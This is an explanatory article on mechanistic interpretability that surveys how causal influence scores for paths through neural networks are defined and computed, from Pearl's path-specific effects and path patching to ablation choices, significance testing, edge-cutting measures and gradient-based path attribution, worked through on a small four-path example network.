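# Causal influence scores for paths through a neural network

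## Background: networks as causal graphs, interventions and paths

A causal influence score for a path measures how much a neural network's output depends on the signal travelling along one route from input to output. Researchers compute the score by replacing, removing or weakening that signal and comparing the outputs, or they estimate it from the network's gradients (the rates at which the output responds to small changes inside the network). These scores are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

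### The computational graph

A trained neural network is a fixed set of calculations that can be drawn as a computational graph. Each *node* computes a value, and each *edge* carries a value from one node to a later one. A node's value on a particular input is its *activation*. A *weight* is a number, fixed by training, that scales the value on an edge. In the simplest networks, a node adds up its weighted incoming values and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A *path* is an unbroken sequence of edges from an input to the output. Because no edge can lead back to an earlier node, a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, is drawn with a separate copy of the nodes for each time step.

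Even small networks have a great many paths. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. A path to one output starts at one pixel and passes through one neuron in each hidden layer, so there are more than a billion paths to that output. With twelve such layers, the count is about 10^28.

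In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the nodes are usually larger than single neurons. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. An *MLP block* transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the *residual stream*, a running sum that passes from layer to layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer in two steps (leaving out a rescaling operation called normalisation):

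h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer, and Attn is the sum of the layer's attention heads. The bare h and h′ on the right-hand sides are *skip connections*, edges that carry a value past a component unchanged. The final state is therefore the input representation plus the output of every component in the network. So an early head has a direct route to the output at its own position in the text, as well as many indirect routes through later heads and MLP blocks.

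The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network into nodes. A node can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and the paths depend on this choice. Researchers do not agree on which unit is right.

### The graph as a causal model

The causal vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his framework, a structural causal model consists of external variables, whose values come from outside the model, internal variables, and an equation for each internal variable that determines its value from its direct causes. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

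A feedforward network has the form of a structural causal model. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states this as a proposition in which each layer of neurons is a set of variables, the layer's functions are the causal equations, and external random variables determine the input. The paper treats this step as trivial and credits it to earlier work. It then defines the average causal effect of an input neuron as the average output when that neuron is set to a chosen value, minus a baseline, with the average taken over the other inputs. To make the calculation manageable, the paper eliminates the hidden neurons by substituting each equation into the next, until only arrows from inputs to outputs remain. This is valid for questions about inputs, but it removes the paths through hidden neurons that a path score is meant to measure.

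Later work kept the hidden variables. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) has a section titled "the compute graph is the causal graph" and applies this idea to a language model with 7 billion parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) presents the same correspondence as a standard framing, in which the chosen distribution of inputs represents the behaviour under study.

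In causal inference in medicine or economics, researchers have to infer the causal graph from limited data and can seldom intervene at will. With a neural network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know every parameter, can read every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. The difficulty is that there are enormous numbers of variables, and apart from the inputs and outputs they have no obvious meaning. The causal claims are about the network's own computations and don't imply that it has learned anything about cause and effect in the world.

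Because a network's causal graph is fully known, finding that one neuron causally affects another adds little. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link from each neuron to all the neurons downstream of it, which merely reproduces the architecture. Scores are meant to measure how much a path matters on a given input, which is not known in advance.

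### Interventions and what they compare

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value the experimenter chooses, regardless of the value its causes would have given it. Pearl writes this as do(Z = z′). The intervention removes the edges into Z and leaves the other edges in place. The new value then propagates forward through the unchanged equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes hard interventions, such as setting a neuron to zero, from soft ones, which replace a node's equation with another.

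Most experiments behind path scores use a pair of inputs. The *reference input* is the one whose prediction needs explaining, and the *counterfactual input* is a contrasting one that supplies replacement values. (Many papers call them "clean" and "corrupted".) *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, one can use *activation patching*, which means running the model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, then running it on the Colosseum prompt and overwriting one chosen activation with its saved value. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark.

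A score depends on the choice of counterfactual input, because patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two inputs. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would find components that track the language of the text, but might miss those that recall the city. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. A component that only registers that the answer should be a country behaves the same way on both prompts, so patching between them will not find it, however much the model relies on it.

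It is also relative to an *output measure*, the single number that the experimenter reads from the output. For language models this is often a logit, the raw score that the network assigns to a possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities, or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. If M is the output measure, the effect of replacing some part S of the network on input x is

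effect of S = M(output on x) − M(output on x with S replaced).

A positive effect means that the original value of S raised the measure relative to the replacement.

### Three kinds of ablation

*Ablation* means switching a part of the network off. Since every node must have some value, "off" needs a definition, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the three in common use:

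- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of inputs.
- *Counterfactual ablation* sets it to its value on another input. The literature also calls this interchange or resample ablation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. A head may have a large, steady output on every input, and later layers may rely on that constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around the average. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper's experiments deliberately use zero ablation anyway, as an aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads outputs nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend counterfactual inputs, partly because replacement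 values from a real run tend to keep the network closer to its normal operating range.

The choice of ablation method can reverse a result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used counterfactual ablation to extract small subgraphs for completing code documentation. With mean ablation instead, the subgraphs in the language models Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), subgraphs had a small advantage on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model tested under counterfactual ablation, but in none under mean ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the replacement values and that the subgraphs had not really specialised. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its ablation method, yet *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block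 Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that papers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit.

### Circuits and faithfulness

The subgraphs in these experiments are *circuits*, parts of the computational graph hypothesised to produce a given behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, for example, it predicts C. In a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLP blocks, two kinds of head do this together. One copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. When B appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses that information to find C. The circuit needs both kinds of head and the edge between them.

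*Faithfulness* is how well a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. One common version divides the circuit's output measure by the full network's, so 1 means full recovery. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary, meaning that removing it degrades the behaviour. They add that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient together, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A high faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, because the full network, treated as a circuit, is always perfectly faithful.

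### Why one score per node can mislead

A node can influence the output along several paths, and these influences can cancel, so one score per node is not enough.

McGrath and colleagues give a minimal case. A value x goes straight to the output, and it also goes to a second component that computes −x and adds that to the output. The sum is zero whatever x is. Changing x changes nothing, so a score for the node as a whole comes out at zero, although both routes carry a strong signal. They called this pattern erasure and found an approximate version of it in their language model, where late MLP layers partly undid what attention layers had contributed. (Ablation can hide a component in another way too, when later layers compensate for the loss, a phenomenon known as self-repair.)

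In a similar case from the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues picked out a neuron in the first hidden layer that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for "3". The 16,384 paths from the neuron to that output included substantial positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. The neuron's own score cannot distinguish this from a case where all the paths are weak.

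Node scores can also obscure how components are connected. Suppose a component A affects the output C only through a third component, B. Alternatively, A might affect C directly, while B takes its input from A and strengthens or weakens that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these two arrangements look identical when one patches whole components. Path patching, which replaces the signal only along chosen paths, can distinguish them because only the second has a direct connection from A to C.

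### A network with four paths

A network small enough to check by hand makes these points easier to follow. It comes from Liu and colleagues and has two inputs, a and b, one hidden node c and one output d:

c = ab

d = a + b − c

Substituting for c gives d = a + b − ab. The reference input is a = b = 1 and the counterfactual input is a = b = 0. Four paths lead to the output:

- a → d
- a → c → d
- b → c → d
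- b → d

The edges a → d and b → d are skip connections around c. The edge from c to d has a weight of −1, so the value of c is subtracted when computing the output.

| a | b | c = ab | d = a + b − c | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | reference input |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | counterfactual input |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | mixed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | mixed |

The output is 1 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual, which leaves a change of 1 to divide among four paths. The mixed rows show why the division is not obvious. While b stays at 1, the output is a + 1 − a, which equals 1 for every value of a, so the direct route from a and the route through c cancel exactly. While b stays at 0, c is 0 whatever the value of a, and the output equals a. Whether the path from a through c matters therefore depends on b. Multiplication at c is enough to cause this. If c were a weighted sum of a and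 b, the effect of each path would be the same whatever happened on the others.

Scoring methods handle that dependence differently and can assign different numbers to the same path in this network, even though every equation is known. This raises the questions of what a given path score measures, under what conditions it describes how information flows through the network, and how to tell which score is better when two disagree.

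## Scores from replacing the signal or the weight on a path

### Path-specific effects

Most path scores build on a definition from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). One of the paper's examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease, so the drug can influence recovery both directly and through aspirin. Researchers can isolate the direct influence by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin and varying the drug, but this method doesn't work for the indirect influence because holding variables fixed never removes the drug's direct influence on recovery.

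Pearl's solution is to let different parts of the model receive different values of the treatment. To find the *natural indirect effect* (NIE), one withholds the drug but gives each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. Any change in recovery then comes from the aspirin. To find the *natural direct effect*, one gives the drug but keeps aspirin at the level the patient would have taken without it. If x* is the original treatment, x the new one, Z(x) the aspirin intake under x, and Y recovery, then

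natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when given a drug that needs aspirin to work. The drug without aspirin does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the patient recovers when treated. Pearl shows that the two effects do sum to the total in linear models.

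The same device works for any chosen set of edges. Suppose a graph has the arrows X → Z, X → W, Z → W, Z → Y and W → Y, and the path of interest is X → Z → W → Y. Neither Z nor W can stay fixed, because both have to pass the signal on. Pearl instead changes which values each equation receives:

Z = f_Z(x)

W = f_W(Z, x*)

Y = f_Y(Z(x*), W)

W receives the new value of Z but the old value of X, and Y receives the new value of W but the old value of Z. The *path-specific effect* is the value of Y in this modified model minus its value when X = x* throughout. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, describes this as roughly how much a change in the cause would change the effect if the change travelled only along that path.

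### The recanting witness

In the modified model, W receives a new value of Z while Y receives the old one. With patients, this is a serious obstacle to estimating effects, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Pearl left open which path-specific effects researchers could still estimate from data.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered the question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at its level without AZT. Pneumonia then needs its with-AZT value on its direct route to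 survival and its without-AZT value on the route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their testimony. There is no recanting witness if researchers instead hold painkiller use at its level without AZT. Because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, blocking the arrow from AZT to headaches has the same effect as blocking the one from painkillers to survival.

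More exactly, R is a recanting witness if an active path leads from the cause to R, and an active path and a blocked path both lead from R to the outcome. If there is a witness, no combination of experiments on the variables can determine the effect. If there is none, and no hidden variable influences more than one observed variable, experiments can determine it. The impossibility proof uses two small models that give the same results in every experiment. In each, the population has three equally common types of person, and R is 0 or 1.

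| Type | Model 1: R untreated | Model 1: R treated | Model 2: R untreated | Model 2: R treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models R is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people, so a randomised trial gives the same results for both. Suppose, though, that the outcome depends on two signals from R, one carrying its untreated value and the other its treated value, and is 0 only if both signals and a fair coin are 0. In model 1 the outcome is never 0, because one of the two values is always 1. In model 2 it is 0 for half of the people of type 3, or one sixth of the population.

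Avin and colleagues note that special cases such as linear models avoid the problem. The problem otherwise persists in statistics. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats effects with this problem as impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions about how the data arose. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) objects that recording an extra intermediate variable can make an effect impossible to estimate, when more information ought to help. It proposes a definition that avoids the problem but measures a different quantity.

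In a neural network, an analyst can calculate a path-specific effect despite a recanting witness, without changing the effect's definition. No unobserved traits distinguish one run from another on the same input, so the analyst can run the network on both inputs and save every value. Where a node would be a recanting witness, the analyst copies it, computes one copy from each input, and connects each later node to the copy it should receive. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) also expresses path-specific effects as interventions on an expanded graph, but a recanting witness still prevents estimation with data from people. In a network, the analyst can run the expanded graph as a program and calculate the effect exactly, although the resulting mixture of values may be one that no real input would produce.

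### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace information between attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Each reference input was an unfinished sentence about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the last words are "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each counterfactual input kept the sentence pattern but contained three unrelated names, so no single name was the right answer.

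Wang and colleagues choose a sending head and one or more receivers. They replace the sender's output with its counterfactual value on the routes to the receivers that pass only through skip connections and MLP blocks, and keep the original signal on routes through other attention heads. Everything after the receivers then runs normally, and the score is the resulting change in the logit difference between the two names. They search backwards, first using the final logits as the receiver to find the heads that directly affect the answer. Those heads, or one of their inputs, then become the receivers for the next round.

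Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a skip connection around each:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Writing the equation out in full and giving each occurrence of x its own label produces one input for each of the four paths:

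G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are the same, G_T gives the same output as the original network. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Expand the graph into a tree. Wherever several later nodes use a node's value, give each of them its own copy of that node and of everything before it. Each copy of the input now belongs to exactly one path.
2. Choose a set of paths that supposedly matter for the behaviour.
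3. Feed the reference input x_r to those paths and the counterfactual input x_c to all the others.
4. Compare the result, G_H(x_r, x_c), with the ordinary output G(x_r).

For example, to test whether the path x → f₀ → A → f₁ is unimportant, one computes f₁(f₀(x_c) + x_r) + f₀(x_r) + x_r. If the path is unimportant, the output should not change. G_H is Pearl's modified model with the treatment change sent along the supposedly unimportant paths. The tree also allows finer distinctions than Pearl's sets of edges. If two chosen paths cross at a node, choosing their edges also activates the routes that switch from one path to the other there, whereas the tree can activate only the two chosen paths.

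All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input, x_c. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues justify this with a network in which three nodes compute the same function f and a later node averages them. If all three nodes receive x_c, the average is f(x_c), a value the later layers could receive on a real input. Three different counterfactual inputs could give an average that no single input would produce. Using a single x_c also saves computation, because a program can compute each repeated term once and store it. Otherwise the amount of computation would grow with the number of paths.

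Wang and colleagues disturb the path under study and look for a drop in performance, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues disturb everything else and check whether performance stays the same, which tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their test mainly to induction heads, and the results led them to revise the standard two-head account.

### How much a set of paths explains

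Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summarise the result with the *average unexplained effect* (AUE) of a hypothesis H. They compare it with the *average total effect* (ATE) of replacing the whole input:

AUE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

ATE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))]

proportion explained = (1 − AUE(H) / ATE(H)) × 100%

Here E is the average over pairs of inputs and δ measures how different two outputs are. δ can be the absolute difference for single numbers, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for probability distributions. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A hypothesis scores 100% if its output always matches the network's, and 0% if it does no better than the hypothesis that no path matters.

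A score is below 0% when the output of a partly patched network is further from the original output than that of a fully patched one. This can happen in the four-path network (c = ab and d = a + b − c) with a reference input of ones and a counterfactual of zeros.

| Paths that receive the reference input | Output d | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 0 | 100% |
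| None | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| a → d | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| a → d and b → d | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| a → c → d and b → c → d | −1 | 2 | −100% |

The paths through c only subtract from the output. If they keep their reference values while the values on the direct paths are replaced, the output falls to −1, which is further from 1 than the counterfactual output of 0.

The third and fourth rows show a different weakness. The path a → d alone reproduces the output perfectly, and adding the equally strong path b → d lowers the score to zero. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that the omitted paths have no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make a similar point with a majority vote among identical components. Any set that contains a majority fully explains the outcome, even though the excluded components work in the same way.

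A large total effect in the denominator can also inflate a hypothesis's score. When δ compares losses (penalties for assigning low probability to the right answer), a network that is usually right and confident has a huge loss on the counterfactual input. The total effect is then so large that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline in such cases.

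The order of averaging and subtracting matters as well. The AUE takes the difference on each pair of inputs and then averages. Some studies average first, and compute

|E[L(G_H(x_r, x_c))] − E[L(G(x_r))]|

where L is the loss. If patching raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the AUE in terms of absolute loss is 1, while the difference between the averages is 0. A hypothesis that is wrong about every input would look perfect.

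Averaging first can be useful for cancelling an effect that isn't of interest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, where the network may favor the animal whose name is more common in text. Adding mirror-image prompts that ask which is smaller cancels this preference, so parts of the network that only track word frequency drop out of the explanation. But the final number doesn't distinguish wanted from unwanted cancellation, and they point out that the faithfulness measure of Wang and colleagues can be affected by unwanted cancellation because it is a difference between averages. They recommend measures such as the average KL divergence, which cannot cancel across inputs. To study one prediction, they fix the reference input and average the signed change in loss over many counterfactuals. They call this *path patching attribution*.

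### Scoring one path or edge at a time

A proportion explained describes a set of paths. An analyst can score a single path by *noising*, which puts the counterfactual signal on that path in a reference run, or by *denoising*, which puts the reference signal on that path in a counterfactual run. The two methods give different results in the four-path network.

| Path | Drop in d when removed from the reference run | Rise in d when restored in the counterfactual run |
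|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −1 | 0 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 |

Neither column adds up to the true change of 1, because c multiplies its inputs. In the reference run, removing either input of c reduces the product to zero, so each of the two paths through c gets the whole effect of −1, and the sum counts it twice. In the counterfactual run, restoring only one input leaves the product at zero, so each path through c gets a score of 0. Removing or restoring both paths through c together has an effect of −1, and doing the same with both direct paths has an effect of 2. These two group effects add up to 1.

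Single edges are cheaper to score than paths, because a graph has far fewer of them. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), uses edge scores to prune a network down to a circuit. It begins with the full graph and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. For each edge that enters the current node, it replaces the signal with its counterfactual value and checks how much further the output distribution moves from that of the full network:

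score of edge e = KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H)

Here G is the full network and H is what remains after earlier deletions. If the score is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently and continues from the smaller graph, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. An edge's score depends on which edges ACDC has already deleted, and therefore on the order in which it visits them.

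Pruning one edge at a time can miss a small circuit. The four-path network outputs a number, so the absolute difference can replace the KL divergence. Deleting any single edge from the full graph changes the output by 1, so with any threshold below 1, the procedure keeps all five edges. Yet the edge a → d alone reproduces the output exactly. To reach that circuit, the procedure would have to delete b → d and c → d together, because deleting either one alone changes the output by more than the threshold.

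### Scaling the weights that leave a node

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, change the network's weights and leave its input alone. They compare a weight to a switch that controls how much of a signal passes to the next layer. For node j, they multiply its outgoing weights w by a factor β and hold all other weights fixed. The *treatment effect* is the resulting change in the class score (the logit of the chosen class):

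TE_j = score with weights βw − score with weights w

With β = 0 the connection disappears. With β between 0 and 1 it becomes weaker.

The next node receives the activation multiplied by the weight w, so multiplying w by β is the same as multiplying the signal on that edge by β. Setting β to 0 is therefore zero ablation of the edge. The method needs no counterfactual input, but zero is an arbitrary replacement value. The method also controls only one step of a path, because once the altered signal reaches the next layer, it spreads to the output along every available connection.

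The algorithm starts at the last hidden layer and a chosen class. It removes each node's connection to that class, records the treatment effect on many images of the class, and applies a *z-test*, which checks whether the average effect differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Ahmad and colleagues use the common 5% threshold. If removing the connection significantly lowers the class score, they call the node necessary and keep it. If removing it significantly raises the score, they call the node noisy or distracting and drop it. They also drop any node that has no significant effect. The necessary nodes become the targets for the next layer back, where the algorithm takes one node at a time and switches off all its connections to those targets together. It repeats this until it reaches the input, and the surviving nodes form the explanatory graph.

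Ahmad and colleagues use complete removal by default, according to their supplementary material. For three of the larger networks, they skip the 10% of weights whose size is closest to the layer's average, reasoning that these weights are likely to be similar to one another. Building a graph with 100 images of one class took 23 seconds for LeNet, a small digit classifier, and almost three hours for ResNet50V2, a much larger image network.

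The treatment effect shows in which direction a node pushes the score, but a node that pushes it down may still be what makes the answer correct. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the four-path network computes "a or b", and c keeps the answer at 1 when both inputs are 1. Deleting c's outgoing weight raises d from 1 to 2, a treatment effect of +1, so c would count as distracting under the rule.

### What the significance test establishes

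Ahmad and colleagues write their criterion as P{TE = 0} < 0.05, which reads as if the probability of no effect had to be below 5%. A significance test instead gives the probability of seeing an average at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true average were zero.

With enough images, almost any effect passes the significance test. The z-statistic is the average effect divided by its standard error, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images. Suppose removing a node changes the class score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across images. On 100 images, z is 0.1, below the usual cut-off of about 1.96. On 40,000 images, z is 2 and the node counts as significant, although its average effect is still 0.01.

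Testing many nodes causes a separate problem. With a 5% threshold, about one in twenty nodes with a true average effect of zero will pass by chance, or about 100 in a layer with 2,000 such nodes. The supplement claims control of type I errors (false positives), but the published algorithm uses the same threshold however many nodes it tests, so the control applies to each test and not to the whole graph. If the test wrongly drops a node, the nodes before it also lose credit for whatever they contribute through it.

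In the last layer, the class score is a weighted sum, so removing node j changes it by exactly −w_j a_j, where w_j is the node's weight and a_j is its activation. If activations cannot be negative, as when negative values are replaced with zero, the sign of the effect depends only on the sign of the weight. A node with a positive weight then needs to be equally active on only four of 100 images, and inactive on the rest, to reach a z-statistic of about 2.

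This calculation assumes that the test compares each node's average across images with zero, as the main paper describes. In the supplement, the mean and variance are instead taken "over all possible changes in one subgraph", which suggests that the test compares each node with other nodes and would be harder to pass.

Ahmad and colleagues also report that the set of retained nodes hardly changes as β varies, and they take this as a sign of reliability. In the last layer, this stability is inevitable because scaling the weight by β makes every treatment effect 1 − β times what it would be under complete removal. The average and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the z-statistic stays the same. In earlier layers, the network's nonlinear functions can break this proportionality, so stability there is more informative.

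A significant result is therefore evidence that removing a node's connections shifts the class score in a consistent direction over the images tested. The average treatment effect, rather than the significance, measures the size of that shift. Large effects of opposite sign on different images can still cancel out and leave an average near zero, as can also happen with a difference between average losses.

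### Cutting an edge

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, define the strength of an arrow in a causal graph without choosing a pair of inputs. They treat an arrow X → Y as a communication channel and ask what happens if someone cuts it. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, the cut end then receives a random input, an independent draw from the usual distribution of X. The strength is the KL divergence between the original joint distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut. For a single arrow, *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes it in an equivalent form that involves only Y and its direct causes:

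strength of X → Y = E[KL(P(Y | all causes) ‖ P_cut(Y | causes other than X))]

Janzing and colleagues derive requirements for such a measure before they define it. If X → Y is the whole graph, the strength should equal the mutual information between X and Y, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. The strength should depend only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. If a set of arrows has zero strength, removing them should leave a graph that still fits the data.

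The last requirement rules out average effects. Let X and Z be independent fair coins, and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ. Switching X from 0 to 1 always changes Y, but the average treatment effect is zero because the switch raises Y when Z is 0 and lowers it when Z is 1. Under the requirements of Janzing and colleagues, the arrow from X to Y has a strength of at least 1 bit. They also stress that a set of arrows can have positive strength even when each arrow in it has none. For example, if Y takes the majority value among three identical copies of a signal, randomizing the input on one arrow never changes Y, because the other two copies still agree, but randomizing the inputs on two arrows can.

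They contrast their measure with Pearl's path-specific effect, which concerns one particular switch from an old value to a new one, as when a patient starts taking a drug. Their measure treats all possible values of X alike. This makes it similar to path patching with randomly drawn counterfactual inputs, but it compares distributions at the end of the arrow, while path patching usually compares outputs of the whole network.

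Applying the measure to the four-path network requires a distribution of inputs. If a and b are independent fair coins, each direct edge into d has a strength of 1 bit, and the edge c → d has a strength of about 0.81 bits. These strengths have no sign, so they don't show that c lowers the output.

A further difficulty is that the KL divergence is infinite for most neural networks, because they are deterministic and have continuous activations. A node's causes determine its exact value before the cut, but after the cut that value is spread over a continuous range. An analyst would have to add noise, group the values into bins, or measure at an output that is already a probability distribution, such as a language model's prediction of the next word.

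*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* points out that edge strengths also aren't shares of a total, and that Janzing and colleagues never intended them to be. In the four-path network, the three edges into d have a combined strength of about 2.81 bits, while the output d contains only about 0.81 bits of information.

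## Scores from gradients along a path

Path patching requires a separate run of the network for each path. The digit classifier that Liu and colleagues studied has three hidden layers, and patching every path to one of its outputs would take about half an hour at a million runs per second. If the classifier had twelve hidden layers, patching every path would take hundreds of trillions of years at the same rate.

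Gradients take much less computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds the derivative of the output measure with respect to every node in a single backward pass from the output. A gradient path score combines the derivatives of the edges along a path.

### From a derivative to a path score

The derivative of an edge is the rate at which the receiving node's value changes when the sending node's value changes slightly. By the chain rule of calculus, the derivatives along a path multiply, and the products for different paths add up. For an input x and an output y,

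∂y/∂x = Σ (over paths from x to y) Π (over edges m → n on the path) ∂n/∂m

Each term belongs to exactly one path, so the formula already divides the derivative among the paths.

In the four-path network (c = ab and d = a + b − c), the edge a → d has derivative 1. The edge a → c has derivative b and the edge c → d has derivative −1, so the product along the path a → c → d is −b. The total derivative of d with respect to a is the sum over these two paths, 1 − b.

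On the reference input, where a = b = 1, this derivative and the one with respect to b are both zero. Yet the output falls from 1 to 0 when both inputs fall to 0. A gradient at a single input can miss a large effect, a problem called saturation.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over many inputs. It moves the input in small steps along a straight line from a *baseline* x′, which plays the role of the counterfactual input, to the input x. If α runs from 0 to 1 along the line, the same averaging gives a score for a path p that starts at input i:

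C(p) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along p at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the four-path network, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, a and b both equal α along the line.

| Path | Product of derivatives at α | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −α | −½ |
| b → c → d | −α | −½ |
| b → d | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 − 2α | 1 |

The contributions add up to the true change of 1, whereas the noising scores for the same paths add up to 0 and the denoising scores add up to 2.

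### Influence of units inside a network

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined a gradient score for units inside a network. They cut the network at a layer into two functions: h, which computes the layer's activations z from the input, and g, which computes the output measure from z. The influence of unit j is its average derivative over a distribution P of inputs:

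influence of j = E[∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x)], with x drawn from P

*Distributional influence* is the gradient of an output measure, averaged over a distribution P of inputs. The analyst chooses the output measure, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", and the distribution. If P contains a single image, the influence is the ordinary gradient at that image. If P contains all images of a class, the influence describes what the network generally relies on for that class. A uniform distribution along the line from a baseline to an input gives a measure similar to integrated gradients.

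Leino and colleagues prove that, for inputs, an average derivative is the only measure that meets three requirements:

- *Linear agreement.* If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's influence is its weight.
- *Distributional marginality.* If two functions have the same derivative with respect to an input wherever P has any probability, the input has the same influence in both.
- *Distribution linearity.* The influence over a mixture of distributions is the corresponding mixture of influences.

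The proof starts with a distribution that has one point and compares the network with a linear function that has the same slope at that point. The first two requirements imply that the influence equals that slope, and the third extends the result to an average over any distribution. Two further requirements extend the result to internal units. A unit's influence must not depend on how the analyst cuts the rest of the network, and a unit that reproduces an input must have the same influence as that input.

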